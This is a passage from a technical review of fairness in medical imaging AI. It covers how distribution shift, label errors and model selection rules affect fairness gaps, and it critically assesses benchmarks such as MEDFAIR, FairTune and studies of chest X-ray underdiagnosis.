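| Extra weight on early mistakes | 24.2 | 28.3 | 30.3 |
| Removing age information | 21.7 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
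| Kurian and colleagues' method | 17.7 | 21.3 | 23.5 |

Ordinary training was equally unfair at every strength of the shift, while the fairness methods lost much of their advantage under stronger shifts. Weighting the worst-off age group was the second-fairest method without a shift but was less fair than ordinary training under the strongest shift. On CheXpert, all the fairness methods stayed fairer than ordinary training, though removing age information was only slightly fairer, at 17.6 against 18.2.

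The decline probably comes mainly from training the model and setting its threshold on younger patients, not from testing it on older ones. Sampling by age changes how many 70-year-olds are in the test split, but not what 70-year-olds are like, so a fixed model with a fixed threshold would have the same TPR at age 70 in every version. Fitting a straight trend over a different age range could also contribute to the decline. Kurian and colleagues show that a fairness method that works well when test patients match the training patients may not work after a shift. However, they report fairness only on the test split, so their results do not show how far the validation split would have misled a developer.

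### Editing images to imitate a shift

A developer who expects a new scanner often has no labelled images from it. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a new scanner would affect a diagnostic model by editing existing test images. They trained a generative model on images labelled with scanner type and patient sex, but not diagnosis. The generative model converts an image into a compact description, then redraws the image from that description with a different scanner or sex, keeping most of the patient's anatomy. The developer runs the diagnostic model on the edited images and measures how its performance changes.

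They tested this on PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on images from one of two scanner makers, then compared the change in average precision predicted by the edited images with the real change on the other maker's images. Average precision summarizes the share of positive calls that are correct as the classifier's threshold falls. The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93. Predictions from simpler edits, such as altering brightness or sharpness, had a correlation of at most 0.30.

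That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that the edits can help choose between models. Performance fell when models moved from one maker's scanners to the other's and rose when they moved in the opposite direction. The 18 results therefore form two clusters, and predictions that only separate the clusters would still produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ measures how well the predictions rank the results, from −1 to 1. If the edits separated the clusters perfectly but ordered the nine models within each cluster at random, τ would average 0.53, slightly above the reported 0.49. The edits predicted which change of scanner would reduce performance, but there is little sign that they identified which models would lose the most.

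Stammel and colleagues did not test the method on fairness gaps. Their closest experiment trained models on one sex and tested them on the other, where the correlation was 0.85, τ was 0.70, and the edits predicted the direction of the change in 83% of cases. But developers normally train on both sexes and want to know whether the performance gap between them will change. They could edit every test image to imitate the new scanner and recalculate the gap, but the result would combine the prediction errors for both groups. For a change of scanner, the average error in predicting overall performance was already 0.017 in one direction and 0.032 in the other, as large as many fairness gaps. In mammography, the correlation was only 0.69, and the edits understated the drop in performance on one scanner.

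### Mislabelling one subgroup

Corrupted labels affect a fairness gap differently depending on whether the model can tell which group a patient belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) developed this idea in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They called how well groups can be told apart subgroup separability, and measured it as the AUROC of a model trained to recognize the group from the image.

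Suppose two groups are the same size, and the hospital records 25% of diseased patients in group B as healthy. An image with a true 60% chance of disease then has a 45% chance of a positive label if it comes from group B. A model that can identify the group learns to score such images at 0.45 for group B and 0.60 for group A, so at a threshold of 0.5 it misses diseased patients with these images only in group B. A model that cannot identify the group learns the average, about 0.53, and classifies these images as positive in both groups. With more label errors, it would start missing patients in both groups, without creating a gap between them.

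Jones and colleagues tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. In each, they mislabelled a random 25% of the positive training images in one group, trained ten models, and compared them with ten models trained on the original labels. They evaluated all the models on the same uncorrupted test labels. Separability ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with separability below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

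However, all six combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and all five below it used skin or retinal images. The experiment therefore cannot fully distinguish the effect of separability from other differences between these kinds of image.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* avoids this problem by using one kind of image throughout. The task is to classify breast tissue on mammograms as dense or not dense. The images are grouped by scanner maker into Hologic (89% of images), GE (8%) and Fujifilm (3%). A model could identify the maker perfectly. For comparison, the researchers also assigned images at random to three equal groups that no model could tell apart.

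In one group at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They set the threshold to give an overall FPR of 10% on the validation split, once using correct validation labels and once using labels with the same bias as the training labels. The table shows each group's TPR against correct test labels and the resulting gap.

| Mislabelled group | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic | TPR gap |
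|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.009 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.164 |
| Fujifilm | Biased | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.182 |
| GE | Correct | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 | 0.161 |
| GE | Biased | 0.931 | 0.726 | 0.901 | 0.205 |
| Hologic | Correct | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 | 0.045 |
| Hologic | Biased | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 | 0.326 |

When a small group was mislabelled, most of the harm came from training, and correct validation labels did not undo it. The validation labels mattered far more for the majority group. Hologic's TPR was 0.898, close to normal, with correct validation labels but only 0.518 with biased ones.

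Most of that collapse follows from how the threshold was set. With Hologic mislabelled, about 19% of the images recorded as not dense were really dense. A good model gives these images high scores, and each one above the threshold counts as a false positive. To keep the measured FPR at 10%, the threshold has to exclude about half of them, even if no image that is truly not dense scores above it. Correctly labelled images of similar density get similar scores, so the threshold excludes about half of those too. Hologic's true FPR fell to 1.2%, below the intended 10%.

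A developer could have avoided this by setting the threshold to reach a chosen TPR instead, because the missed positives were nearly a random sample and so barely affected the measured TPR. For the same reason, the TPR measured on the biased validation labels would still have been only about one half for Hologic, so a developer who checked both rates would have noticed the problem.

The randomly assigned groups behaved as Jones and colleagues predicted. With correct validation labels, mislabelling one group barely changed any group's TPR. With biased validation labels, TPR fell from about 0.91 to 0.83 in all three groups, and the gap between them was 0.002. A developer selecting for a small gap would have missed this fall in TPR.

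### The "biased ruler" effect

Errors in test labels can make a model look more or less fair than it is, even if the model was trained on correct labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* calls this the "biased ruler" effect. The paper uses MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, in which each tumour has one outline checked by experts and another drawn by software. The software's outlines are worse for younger patients.

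The researchers trained models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups and measured how well the outlines overlapped, using the Dice score.

| Training labels | Test labels | Age 40 or under | Age 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Software | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model and predictions, so the software's outlines alone made the gap 40% larger. The third row describes a different model, which learned from the software's outlines and was less fair by the expert standard.

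These differences are small for a sample of 349 patients per group, which gives the gap in the first row a standard error of about 0.016. The researchers tested whether the age groups differed within each row, but not whether the gap differed between rows. When they replaced expert outlines with software outlines in the older group's training data, but only where the software outlines were best, the gap against expert labels rose to 0.057, which they considered no meaningful change. The third row's increase is only somewhat larger, so it is weak evidence that training on software labels amplifies unfairness.

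Biased labels can also hide a gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* shows this on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face photographs rather than medical images. The researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. They then compared the model's outlines with both the corrupted and the original ones, and measured the difference in overlap between men and women in percentage points.

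| Women's outlines shrunk | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

At 50%, the gap measured with the corrupted labels is larger than the true gap. From 50% to 75%, the measured gap shrinks slightly while the true gap triples. At 100%, the measured gap almost disappears.

Whether label errors lower or raise a group's measured score depends on whether the model has learned those errors. When half the women's outlines are too small, the model still draws most women's outlines fairly accurately and scores lower wherever the label is wrong. When all of them are too small, it learns to draw women's outlines too small and scores well because the labels have the same error. The breast MRI model is like the first case, because it was trained on experts' labels and had not learned the software's errors. Those errors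 were worse for younger patients, so they added to an existing gap. If the software had been worse for older patients, its errors would have reduced or reversed the measured gap.

In the neck MRI study by Juni and colleagues, shared errors shrank the measured age gap but made it statistically significant, an effect they call "false confidence". They call the exaggerated gap in breast MRI "false magnitude". They suggest that scores both much higher and much less variable than scores against expert labels are a warning sign.

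Biased labels can also lead a developer who chooses the model with the smallest measured gap to reject a fairer and more accurate one. In the face experiment with half the women's outlines shrunk, the researchers trained a second model to outline everyone in the style of the uncorrupted labels. It reduced the true gap from 5.5 to 0.5 points and improved average overlap from 93.1% to 96.7%. But its measured gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0 points because its correct outlines did not match the shrunken ones.

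Developers who have no correct labels can look for places where a model confidently disagrees with labels it did not train on. In the face experiment, this check flagged 2% of the labelled area when no labels were corrupted and 8% when half the women's outlines were wrong. When all of the women's outlines were wrong, it flagged only 3%, because the model had learned the errors. On a collection of skin lesion images, the same check flagged 27% for darker skin and 14% for lighter skin, but nobody knows how much of this comes from bad labels and how much from lesions that are harder to outline.

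### Radiologists' checks of chest X-ray labels

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) checked for label errors in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two chest X-ray collections used for fairness research. Two experts re-read 120 images from each collection, and each expert disagreed with the recorded label for between 41% and 51% of the images. In MIMIC-CXR, at least one expert disagreed on 71 images, and for 61 of them the original radiologist's report supported the expert. Software had apparently misread most of these reports, for example by missing a negation.

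These totals cover all patients together, but Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) measured errors by patient group in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They selected 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software, the CheXpert labeller, had labelled "No Finding", with about 200 from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. A radiologist read each report and found that only 64.1% actually described no finding.

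Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. Models also had their lowest AUROC in the oldest patients, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that label errors may be partly responsible. They add that older patients often have several conditions, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to classify.

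The result for ethnicity is only weakly reassuring. With about 400 reports per ethnic group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.034, so the check could easily have missed a difference of 0.05. Nobody re-read the reports that the software had labelled as having a finding, so any errors among those went undetected. The radiologist also never saw the images, and so could not detect findings that the original radiologists had overlooked.

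### Does underdiagnosis come from the models or the labels?

A dispute about a well-known fairness result in medical imaging centers on the quality of these labels. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict "no finding". They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the model predicted no finding but the records showed one. In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common in several groups, including Black patients and younger patients.

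They argued that random noise could not explain this, because noise should increase both kinds of error, but the groups with more missed findings had fewer false alarms. They acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records, which might already contain the same bias, and that nobody had tested the labelling software separately by patient group.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) replied that the experiment could not show whether the models were biased. The data had been split at random, so the test labels had the same kinds of errors as the training labels. A model that had learned to underdiagnose a group could therefore show no gap, because its predictions would match that group's wrong labels, while a fair model could show a gap because its predictions would not match them.

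This is correct, but label errors can produce only certain gaps. If doctors record some of a group's sick patients as healthy, a fair model will appear to raise extra false alarms in that group, while its measured rate of missed findings stays roughly right. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more missed findings and fewer false alarms, so underdiagnosis by doctors can't by itself make a fair model produce their result. Recording healthy patients as sick could raise the measured rate of missed findings, but it would not explain the lower rate of false alarms.

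Differences in prevalence are a better explanation, which Bernhardt and colleagues also raise. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A model that can estimate age from an image will predict "no finding" more often for younger patients. With one threshold for everyone, it will miss more of their findings and raise fewer false alarms, as in Pfohl and colleagues' simulation. These misses could still harm younger patients, but the remedy would be different. Developers can adjust for prevalence by changing thresholds or reweighting the training data, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues think that systematic mislabelling probably requires new labels.

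A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), concerns other differences between the groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues later accounted for one such difference by comparing patients of similar age, most of the significant FPR gaps between insurance groups disappeared.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that does not depend on software labels. It compares CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports without separate diagnostic labels, with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images labelled by other radiologists. For three findings, including fluid around the lungs, the model had larger gaps in missed cases by sex, age and race than the radiologists did. If the gaps came only from harder cases in some groups,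 the radiologists should have had similar ones.

The comparison is less decisive than its p-values imply. One is about 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is too small for any sample of 666 images to justify, and the test probably treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as independent data. Only about 5% of CheXpert images are from Black patients. If the test images have a similar mix, the race gap depends on about 36 images, and only some of those show any given finding. The radiologists being tested may also share habits with those who made the reference labels, which would make the tested radiologists' errors look smaller.

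The models probably miss more findings in some groups when all groups share the same threshold. It is much less clear how much of this they learned from biased diagnoses. The age results are evidence against label errors as the main cause, at least errors of the kind Zhang and colleagues measured, because underdiagnosis in MIMIC-CXR was most common in the young, while the "No Finding" labels were most accurate in younger adults.

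### From imposed conditions to real hospitals

These experiments show that a particular change can alter a fairness gap, but not how often hospitals differ in that way or by how much. The researchers chose the size of each change. A 30% error rate confined to one scanner maker produced a TPR gap of 0.326, but no audit has found errors concentrated like that in real mammography data. In the MIMIC-CXR check, errors were common in every group, and none of the mislabelling experiments reproduced that.

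The imposed errors were also simpler than real ones. Both classification experiments randomly selected which patients to mislabel within a group or density category. Doctors are more likely to miss faint or unusual disease, and a model trained on their labels can learn to miss it too. Both experiments treated the original labels as correct, although Jones and colleagues note that some of their datasets may already include underdiagnosed patients.

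Changing one factor at a time also removes the connections between factors. The older patients Kurian and colleagues sampled still came from the same hospital, with the same scanners and referral habits. Older patients at another hospital might be sicker, or more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. Stammel and colleagues matched their real comparison images by age and pneumonia status, which isolates the effect of the scanner but excludes the differences in patient mix that a new hospital would bring. Their generative model was also trained on images from the new scanner, and it could not have imitated a scanner missing from its training data.

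Hospitals may define the same findings differently. For this reason, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of missed rare findings in chest X-rays, keeps each dataset's own labels, patient groups and splits instead of translating labels between datasets. This avoids mistaking a difference in definitions for a difference in fairness, but it means the study cannot measure how one model's fairness gap changes between hospitals.

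## Benchmarks of selection criteria on data from one source

Most developers have one dataset, a set of candidate models and a rule for choosing among them. Until recently, there was little evidence on how much that rule matters for fairness. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) screened about 1,000 papers on fairness in machine learning, mostly from 2018 to 2022. About 300 dealt with a specific stage of building a model, but they found none that measured the effect on fairness of testing and validation choices, including the performance measure, the size of the splits and the number of repeated trials.

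The review did find two papers in which tuning hyperparameters made models fairer without making them less accurate. In one, the settings for regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, had the most influence.

### The metric used to compare models

Forde and colleagues argued in 2021 that the metric a developer uses to compare models can determine which group the chosen model favours. Suppose two models each sort images into ten equally common classes with 94% accuracy. One is 94% accurate in every class, while the other is perfect in nine classes and 40% accurate in the tenth. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to avoid the second model.

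The 50 chest X-ray models trained by Forde and colleagues showed a milder version of this problem, with nearly equal AUROCs but very different TPR gaps. However, Forde and colleagues did not select any of the models. To show that the choice of metric affects outcomes for patients, they would have had to choose one model by AUROC and another by TPR gap on one set of patients, then compare the two on a different set. Since chance could explain much of the variation in the gaps, the two metrics could pick different models whose gaps turn out to be similar in new patients.

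### Three selection rules compared

Zong and colleagues carried out the missing comparison as part of MEDFAIR, a benchmark of eleven training methods on ten datasets, including chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, lung CT and brain MRI. They trained over 7,000 models for the full benchmark. To compare selection rules, they used only ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average error and has no fairness term.

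For each of 18 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, they trained candidate models with different learning rates and applied three selection rules to the validation results: best overall AUROC, best worst-group AUROC on the Pareto front, and distance to the optimum (DTO). They then ranked the three chosen models from 1 to 3 on the test split. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better and smaller gaps get better ranks.

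| Selection rule | Worst-group AUROC | AUROC gap | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall AUROC | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.56 |
| DTO | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Best worst-group AUROC | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.29 |

Three equally good rules would each average about 2. The Friedman test checks whether the averages are further apart than chance would produce. If they are, the Nemenyi test checks each pair of rules against a critical difference, which for k rules and N combinations is

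critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The constant q is 2.343 for three rules at the 5% level, so with 18 combinations two average ranks must differ by at least 0.78 for the difference to be significant. On worst-group AUROC, the worst-group rule ranked significantly better than the overall rule, by an average of 1.04 places. On overall AUROC, it ranked an average of 0.73 places worse, which is below the threshold for significance.

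That second result only just missed significance, so it does not show that the worst-group rule has no downside. The downside was small, though, as the rule lowered overall AUROC by less than 0.01 on average over the 18 combinations. It raised worst-group AUROC by about 0.01 on average.

The result for the gap is also borderline. The worst-group rule ranked 0.64 places better than the overall rule, which is less than the critical difference. However, the published data contain an error. For sex in one brain MRI dataset, they list a worst-group AUROC of 0.785 and a gap of 0.249, which would put the other group's AUROC above the maximum of 1. Elsewhere, the paper lists a gap of 0.030 for the same model. Correcting the error could make the difference between the two rules significant.

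The test also treats the 18 combinations as independent, but they come from only nine datasets. The three CheXpert combinations, for example, group the same X-rays by age, sex and race. With nine independent combinations, the critical difference would be 1.10, and even the result for worst-group AUROC would fall just short of it. The effective number of independent combinations is probably between nine and 18.

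### Large and small datasets

Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.08. The table shows worst-group test AUROC for some of the combinations.

| Dataset and attribute | Images or scans | Overall rule | Worst-group rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 370,955 | 0.806 | 0.811 | +0.004 |
| CheXpert, sex | 222,793 | 0.881 | 0.887 | +0.006 |
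| HAM10000 (skin lesions), age | 9,948 | 0.768 | 0.775 | +0.008 |
| PAPILA (retina), age | 420 | 0.559 | 0.532 | −0.027 |
| OCT (retina), age | 384 | 0.983 | 0.914 | −0.068 |
| COVID-CT-MD (lungs), age | 305 | 0.570 | 0.650 | +0.080 |

In the two chest X-ray collections, the worst-group rule did better for age, sex and race, but never by more than 0.006. That is about as large as the sampling error in one group's AUROC, although comparing two models on the same patients is more precise. In the smallest datasets, the changes were ten times as large, and some were gains while others were losses. Only about 16 of the roughly 61 patients in the COVID-CT-MD test split are over 60, so a few of them could account for most of the 0.08 gain on that dataset.

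A developer with plenty of data can therefore expect the worst-group rule to help a little, at least when choosing among models as similar as these. Ordinary training had only the learning rate to tune, and each run already used worst-group validation AUROC to determine when to stop. The rules might produce more different results with a more varied set of candidates.

### Fairness methods against ordinary training

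Zong and colleagues then used the worst-group rule to select a model for each of the eleven training methods, ten of which are alternatives to ordinary training. Some of the ten train the model on more images from small groups, some remove information about group membership, and others aim for general robustness. None of the ten was significantly better than ordinary training on worst-group AUROC, the AUROC gap or overall AUROC.

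The methods may still differ in quality. The critical difference grows with the number of methods, and for eleven methods and 18 combinations it is about 3.6 places. A method could therefore rank three places above ordinary training on average and still not be significantly better.

SWAD ranked first on both worst-group and overall AUROC. It averages a network's weights over many training steps and uses no information about patient groups. For age in HAM10000, its worst-group AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.775 for ordinary training. In some cases it improved performance for every group but more for the better-performing group, which widened the gap.

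They also tested the selected models, unchanged, on data from a different source. They paired CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR, and brain scans from 1.5-tesla MRI machines with scans from 3-tesla machines. Again, no method significantly beat ordinary training, and some that had ranked above it on the original source now ranked below it. SWAD still came first on worst-group and overall AUROC. With only two pairs of datasets, they could have detected only very large differences. They also selected every model with the worst-group rule, so the results don't show whether another rule would have chosen models that did better on the new source.

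### Searching for layers that generalize fairly

In *FairTune*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) used validation fairness to guide a much larger search. They started from the premise that large networks fit their training images so well that no gap between groups remains there for a fairness penalty to reduce. When they fine-tuned a large network on PAPILA, every group's AUROC approached 1 on the training images, but one group fell behind on the validation images.

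Their remedy is to limit how much of the network changes during training. They begin with a vision transformer that has already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It has 12 blocks of three parts each, or 36 parts in total. Retraining more parts lets the network adapt better to medical images but also makes overfitting easier, and the best compromise may depend on the dataset and the patient groups. FairTune searches for it as follows:

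1. Choose a learning rate and decide for each of the 36 parts whether to retrain it or leave it frozen.
2. Train the chosen parts on the training split in the ordinary way, with no fairness term.
3. Calculate each group's AUROC on the validation split and record the lowest.
4. Use the results so far to propose a new combination that resembles the more successful ones, and abandon unpromising attempts early.
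5. After between 40 and 100 attempts, depending on the dataset, keep the model with the highest worst-group validation AUROC.

There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to choose the parts, so the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. On Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, the search took 48 hours on a graphics processor. Retraining the whole network took 14 hours with learning-rate tuning and about one hour without it.

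FairTune averaged a worst-group test AUROC of 0.831 across 14 combinations of dataset and attribute, compared with 0.767 for retraining the whole network. The average gap between groups was 0.036 with FairTune and 0.046 with full retraining. Dutt and colleagues chose the learning rate for both methods by worst-group validation AUROC, so the improvement came from choosing which parts to retrain.

They repeated the search with overall validation AUROC as the target to isolate the effect of the selection criterion. The table shows test results averaged over nine combinations from five datasets.

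| Method | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole network | 0.785 | 0.751 | 0.037 |
| Search for best overall AUROC | 0.835 | 0.804 | 0.050 |
| Search for best worst-group AUROC | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.034 |

Most of the improvement for the worst-off group came from the search itself rather than the choice of criterion. Searching for the best overall AUROC raised worst-group AUROC by 0.053, and switching to the worst-group criterion added another 0.018. The criterion mattered more for the gap between groups, which widened under the overall search but ended slightly below its original level under the worst-group search.

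The worst-group search also produced the higher overall AUROC on the test split in eight of the nine combinations. This is puzzling, because if validation results reliably predicted test results, the search for overall AUROC should usually have scored higher on that measure, as the overall rule did in MEDFAIR. Perhaps the worst-group target discourages overfitting. The two searches did choose different parts of the model to retrain, and the overall search was more likely to retrain the feed-forward layers in the last four blocks. But the result could also be due to chance, and Dutt and colleagues report no repeated searches that could test this.

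### Few patients in the smallest groups

Dutt and colleagues give no standard errors or confidence intervals in their results tables, so the table here gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty based on group sizes. It uses Hanley and McNeil's formula and assumes a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent images. The paper's counts for PAPILA duplicate those for another dataset, so the PAPILA figures are estimates based on the group sizes and disease rates in MEDFAIR.

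| Dataset and group | Diseased images, validation | Standard error | Diseased images, test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, 60 or under | 1 or 2 | 0.20 or more | 3 | 0.16 |
| OL3I, 60 or under | 13 | 0.07 | 25 | 0.05 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, darker skin | 46 | 0.04 | 45 | 0.04 |
| HAM10000, over 60 | 97 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.03 |

In OL3I, the model predicts from a CT scan whether a patient will be diagnosed with heart disease within a year. When patients were grouped by age, changing the selection criterion raised worst-group AUROC from 0.684 to 0.701, a gain much smaller than the standard error in the younger group. In PAPILA, the search could make up to 100 attempts, each evaluated partly on the model's scores for one or two diseased eyes, and where there were two, they might have come from the same person.

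A large number of images can also be misleading. The test split for OASIS, a brain MRI collection, has 1,248 images, but they are slices of three-dimensional scans. Every subgroup count in the validation and test splits is a multiple of 52, which suggests that each scan contributed 52 slices. If so, the test split contains only 24 scans, or 12 for each age group.

Even so, the ablation results are too consistent to dismiss as noise. Switching to the worst-group criterion improved worst-group AUROC in eight of the nine combinations and reduced the gap in eight. If the criterion made no difference and the combinations were independent, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The combinations share patients, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. It supports a benefit on average but gives little indication of the size of the benefit for any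 one dataset.

### An average gain does not need an accurate ranking

In both benchmarks, choosing models by worst-group validation AUROC gave better worst-group results on the test split. Even a validation split that ranks models only weakly by fairness can produce this result, so the result does not show that the ranking is correct.

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates whose true worst-group AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the validation values have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, the validation split puts only about 60% of pairs of models in the right order. Yet the candidate with the best validation value will be better than a randomly chosen one by

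1.87 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.011

on average, where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. That is about the average gain in MEDFAIR. The comparison is only approximate, since MEDFAIR compared the worst-group rule with the overall rule rather than with a random choice. But it shows that the rule can be worth using even when the validation split gets two pairs in five the wrong way round.

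Measuring how well validation results rank the candidate models would require validation and test results for every candidate, including the rejected ones. Zong and colleagues and Dutt and colleagues focus on the test results of the models they selected. These results can show that one selection rule beats another, but not how often the model ranked first on the validation split did worse on the test split than a rejected one.

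### Choosing a fairer model without harming any group

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a direct check. It compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, averaging over five runs. Only two of the datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, are medical. The others contain photographs of people or birds.

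They first chose an ordinary model by DTO as a strong baseline. For each other method, they then looked for candidates that performed better than the baseline in both groups and took the one with the smallest gap. If there were none, they accepted a model that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense, and failing that, the model closest to the baseline among those that were worse for both. They never chose a model that helped the better-off group and harmed the other. The rule therefore levels down only when no candidate improves on the baseline in both groups.

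As in MEDFAIR, carefully tuned ordinary training was hard to beat. The choice of optimizer and pre-trained weights affected fairness more than model depth or batch size did, so Tan and colleagues suggest tuning those first. They most recommend random augmentation, which rotates, shifts or otherwise alters training images and needs no information about patient groups. On Fitzpatrick17k, it raised worst-group AUROC from 0.884 to 0.902 and reduced the gap from 0.029 to 0.025. On HAM10000, where the groups are younger and older patients, it did not help the worse-off group.

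| Method on HAM10000 | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 |
| Random augmentation | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 |
| Bias mimicking | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.030 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| CLIP with a debiasing step | 0.525 | 0.534 | 0.022 |

Bias mimicking, which resamples the training images so that group membership no longer helps predict the diagnosis, did better than ordinary training on all three measures. Penalizing the gap between groups narrowed it almost as much but lowered performance for the group that was already worse off.

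CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions, classified skin lesions by matching each image to a written description, without being trained on that task. It has the smallest gap in the table but is barely better than guessing, so a developer who selected for the smallest gap would choose the least useful of the five models. Tan and colleagues also tested larger vision-language models, but not on the two medical datasets, because those models don't produce the calibrated probabilities needed for an AUROC.

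### How often the validation verdict held

Tan and colleagues then checked whether each selected model compared with the baseline the same way on the test split as it had on the validation split. One method could not be used on one dataset, which left 90 selected models.

| Compared with the baseline | Preference on validation | Selected models, test split |
|---|---|---|
| Better for both groups | First choice | 29 |
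| Better for the worse-off group only | Second choice | 9 |
| Worse for both groups | Last resort | 39 |
| Better for the better-off group only | Never chosen | 13 |

Across all methods, 49 of the 90 models (54%) fell into the same category on both splits. Roughly a third would match by chance, so the validation split was informative but far from reliable. In 13 cases, the selected model turned out to have the one pattern that the rule is supposed to exclude.

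How well validation results held on the test split varied widely by method. Random augmentation was better than the baseline for both groups in all seven datasets, on both validation and test. A method that retrains only the network's last layer on group-balanced data was also better for both groups in all seven datasets on validation, but in only two on test. OxonFair, which adjusts a finished model to meet a fairness target on the validation data, stayed in the same category from validation to test in three of six datasets.

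Distribution shift is unlikely to explain most of these changes, because Tan and colleagues generally split the datasets at random. Sampling error and selection optimism are more likely causes. The baseline's results also differ between the two splits.

However, the 54% figure probably understates how useful the validation split is. The categories have sharp boundaries, so a model almost identical to the baseline can change category when one group's result moves by 0.001. A developer could avoid many of these reversals by requiring a candidate to beat the baseline by more than the standard error of the difference, but hardly any candidate would meet that requirement with groups as small as those in PAPILA.

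## Many models tested at external hospitals

Benchmarks that use a single data source cannot show whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections. The models with the best overall AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have the best AUROC elsewhere, but those with the smallest fairness gaps often did not keep that advantage. They also compared rules for choosing a model before seeing any external data, and the rule that performed best is now disputed.

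### How the study worked

There are 3,456 models, one for each combination of four prediction tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. The tasks are to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, and to predict "no finding". The attributes are age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

One of the six methods is ordinary training. ReSample and GroupDRO give more weight to groups that are small or on which the model performs poorly. DANN trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the patient's group from the main network's features, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. CDANN does the same separately for patients with and without the disease. The last method averages a network's weights over training and doesn't use patient groups. Training stopped for every model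 when its worst-group validation AUROC stopped improving, so fairness had some influence even on ordinary training.

For each attribute, the fairness gap compares two groups: patients aged 80 or over with those aged 18 to 40, women with men, Black with White patients, or Black women with White men. For the three diseases, the gap is the difference in TPR between the groups. For "no finding", it is the difference in FPR, because a false positive there means calling an ill patient healthy. In both cases, a gap means the model misses illness more often in one group.

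On MIMIC-CXR itself, ordinary models for enlarged hearts had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the two age groups. The fairness methods GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar overall AUROC. However, among models predicting "no finding", those with smaller age gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between the age groups, with a correlation of −0.85.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much information about a patient's group each model's features contain, which they call demographic encoding. They froze the features and trained a simple classifier to predict the group from them. In the five examples they report, models with more encoding tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. They suspect that these models use a patient's group as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

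The external datasets differ from MIMIC-CXR in many ways at once.

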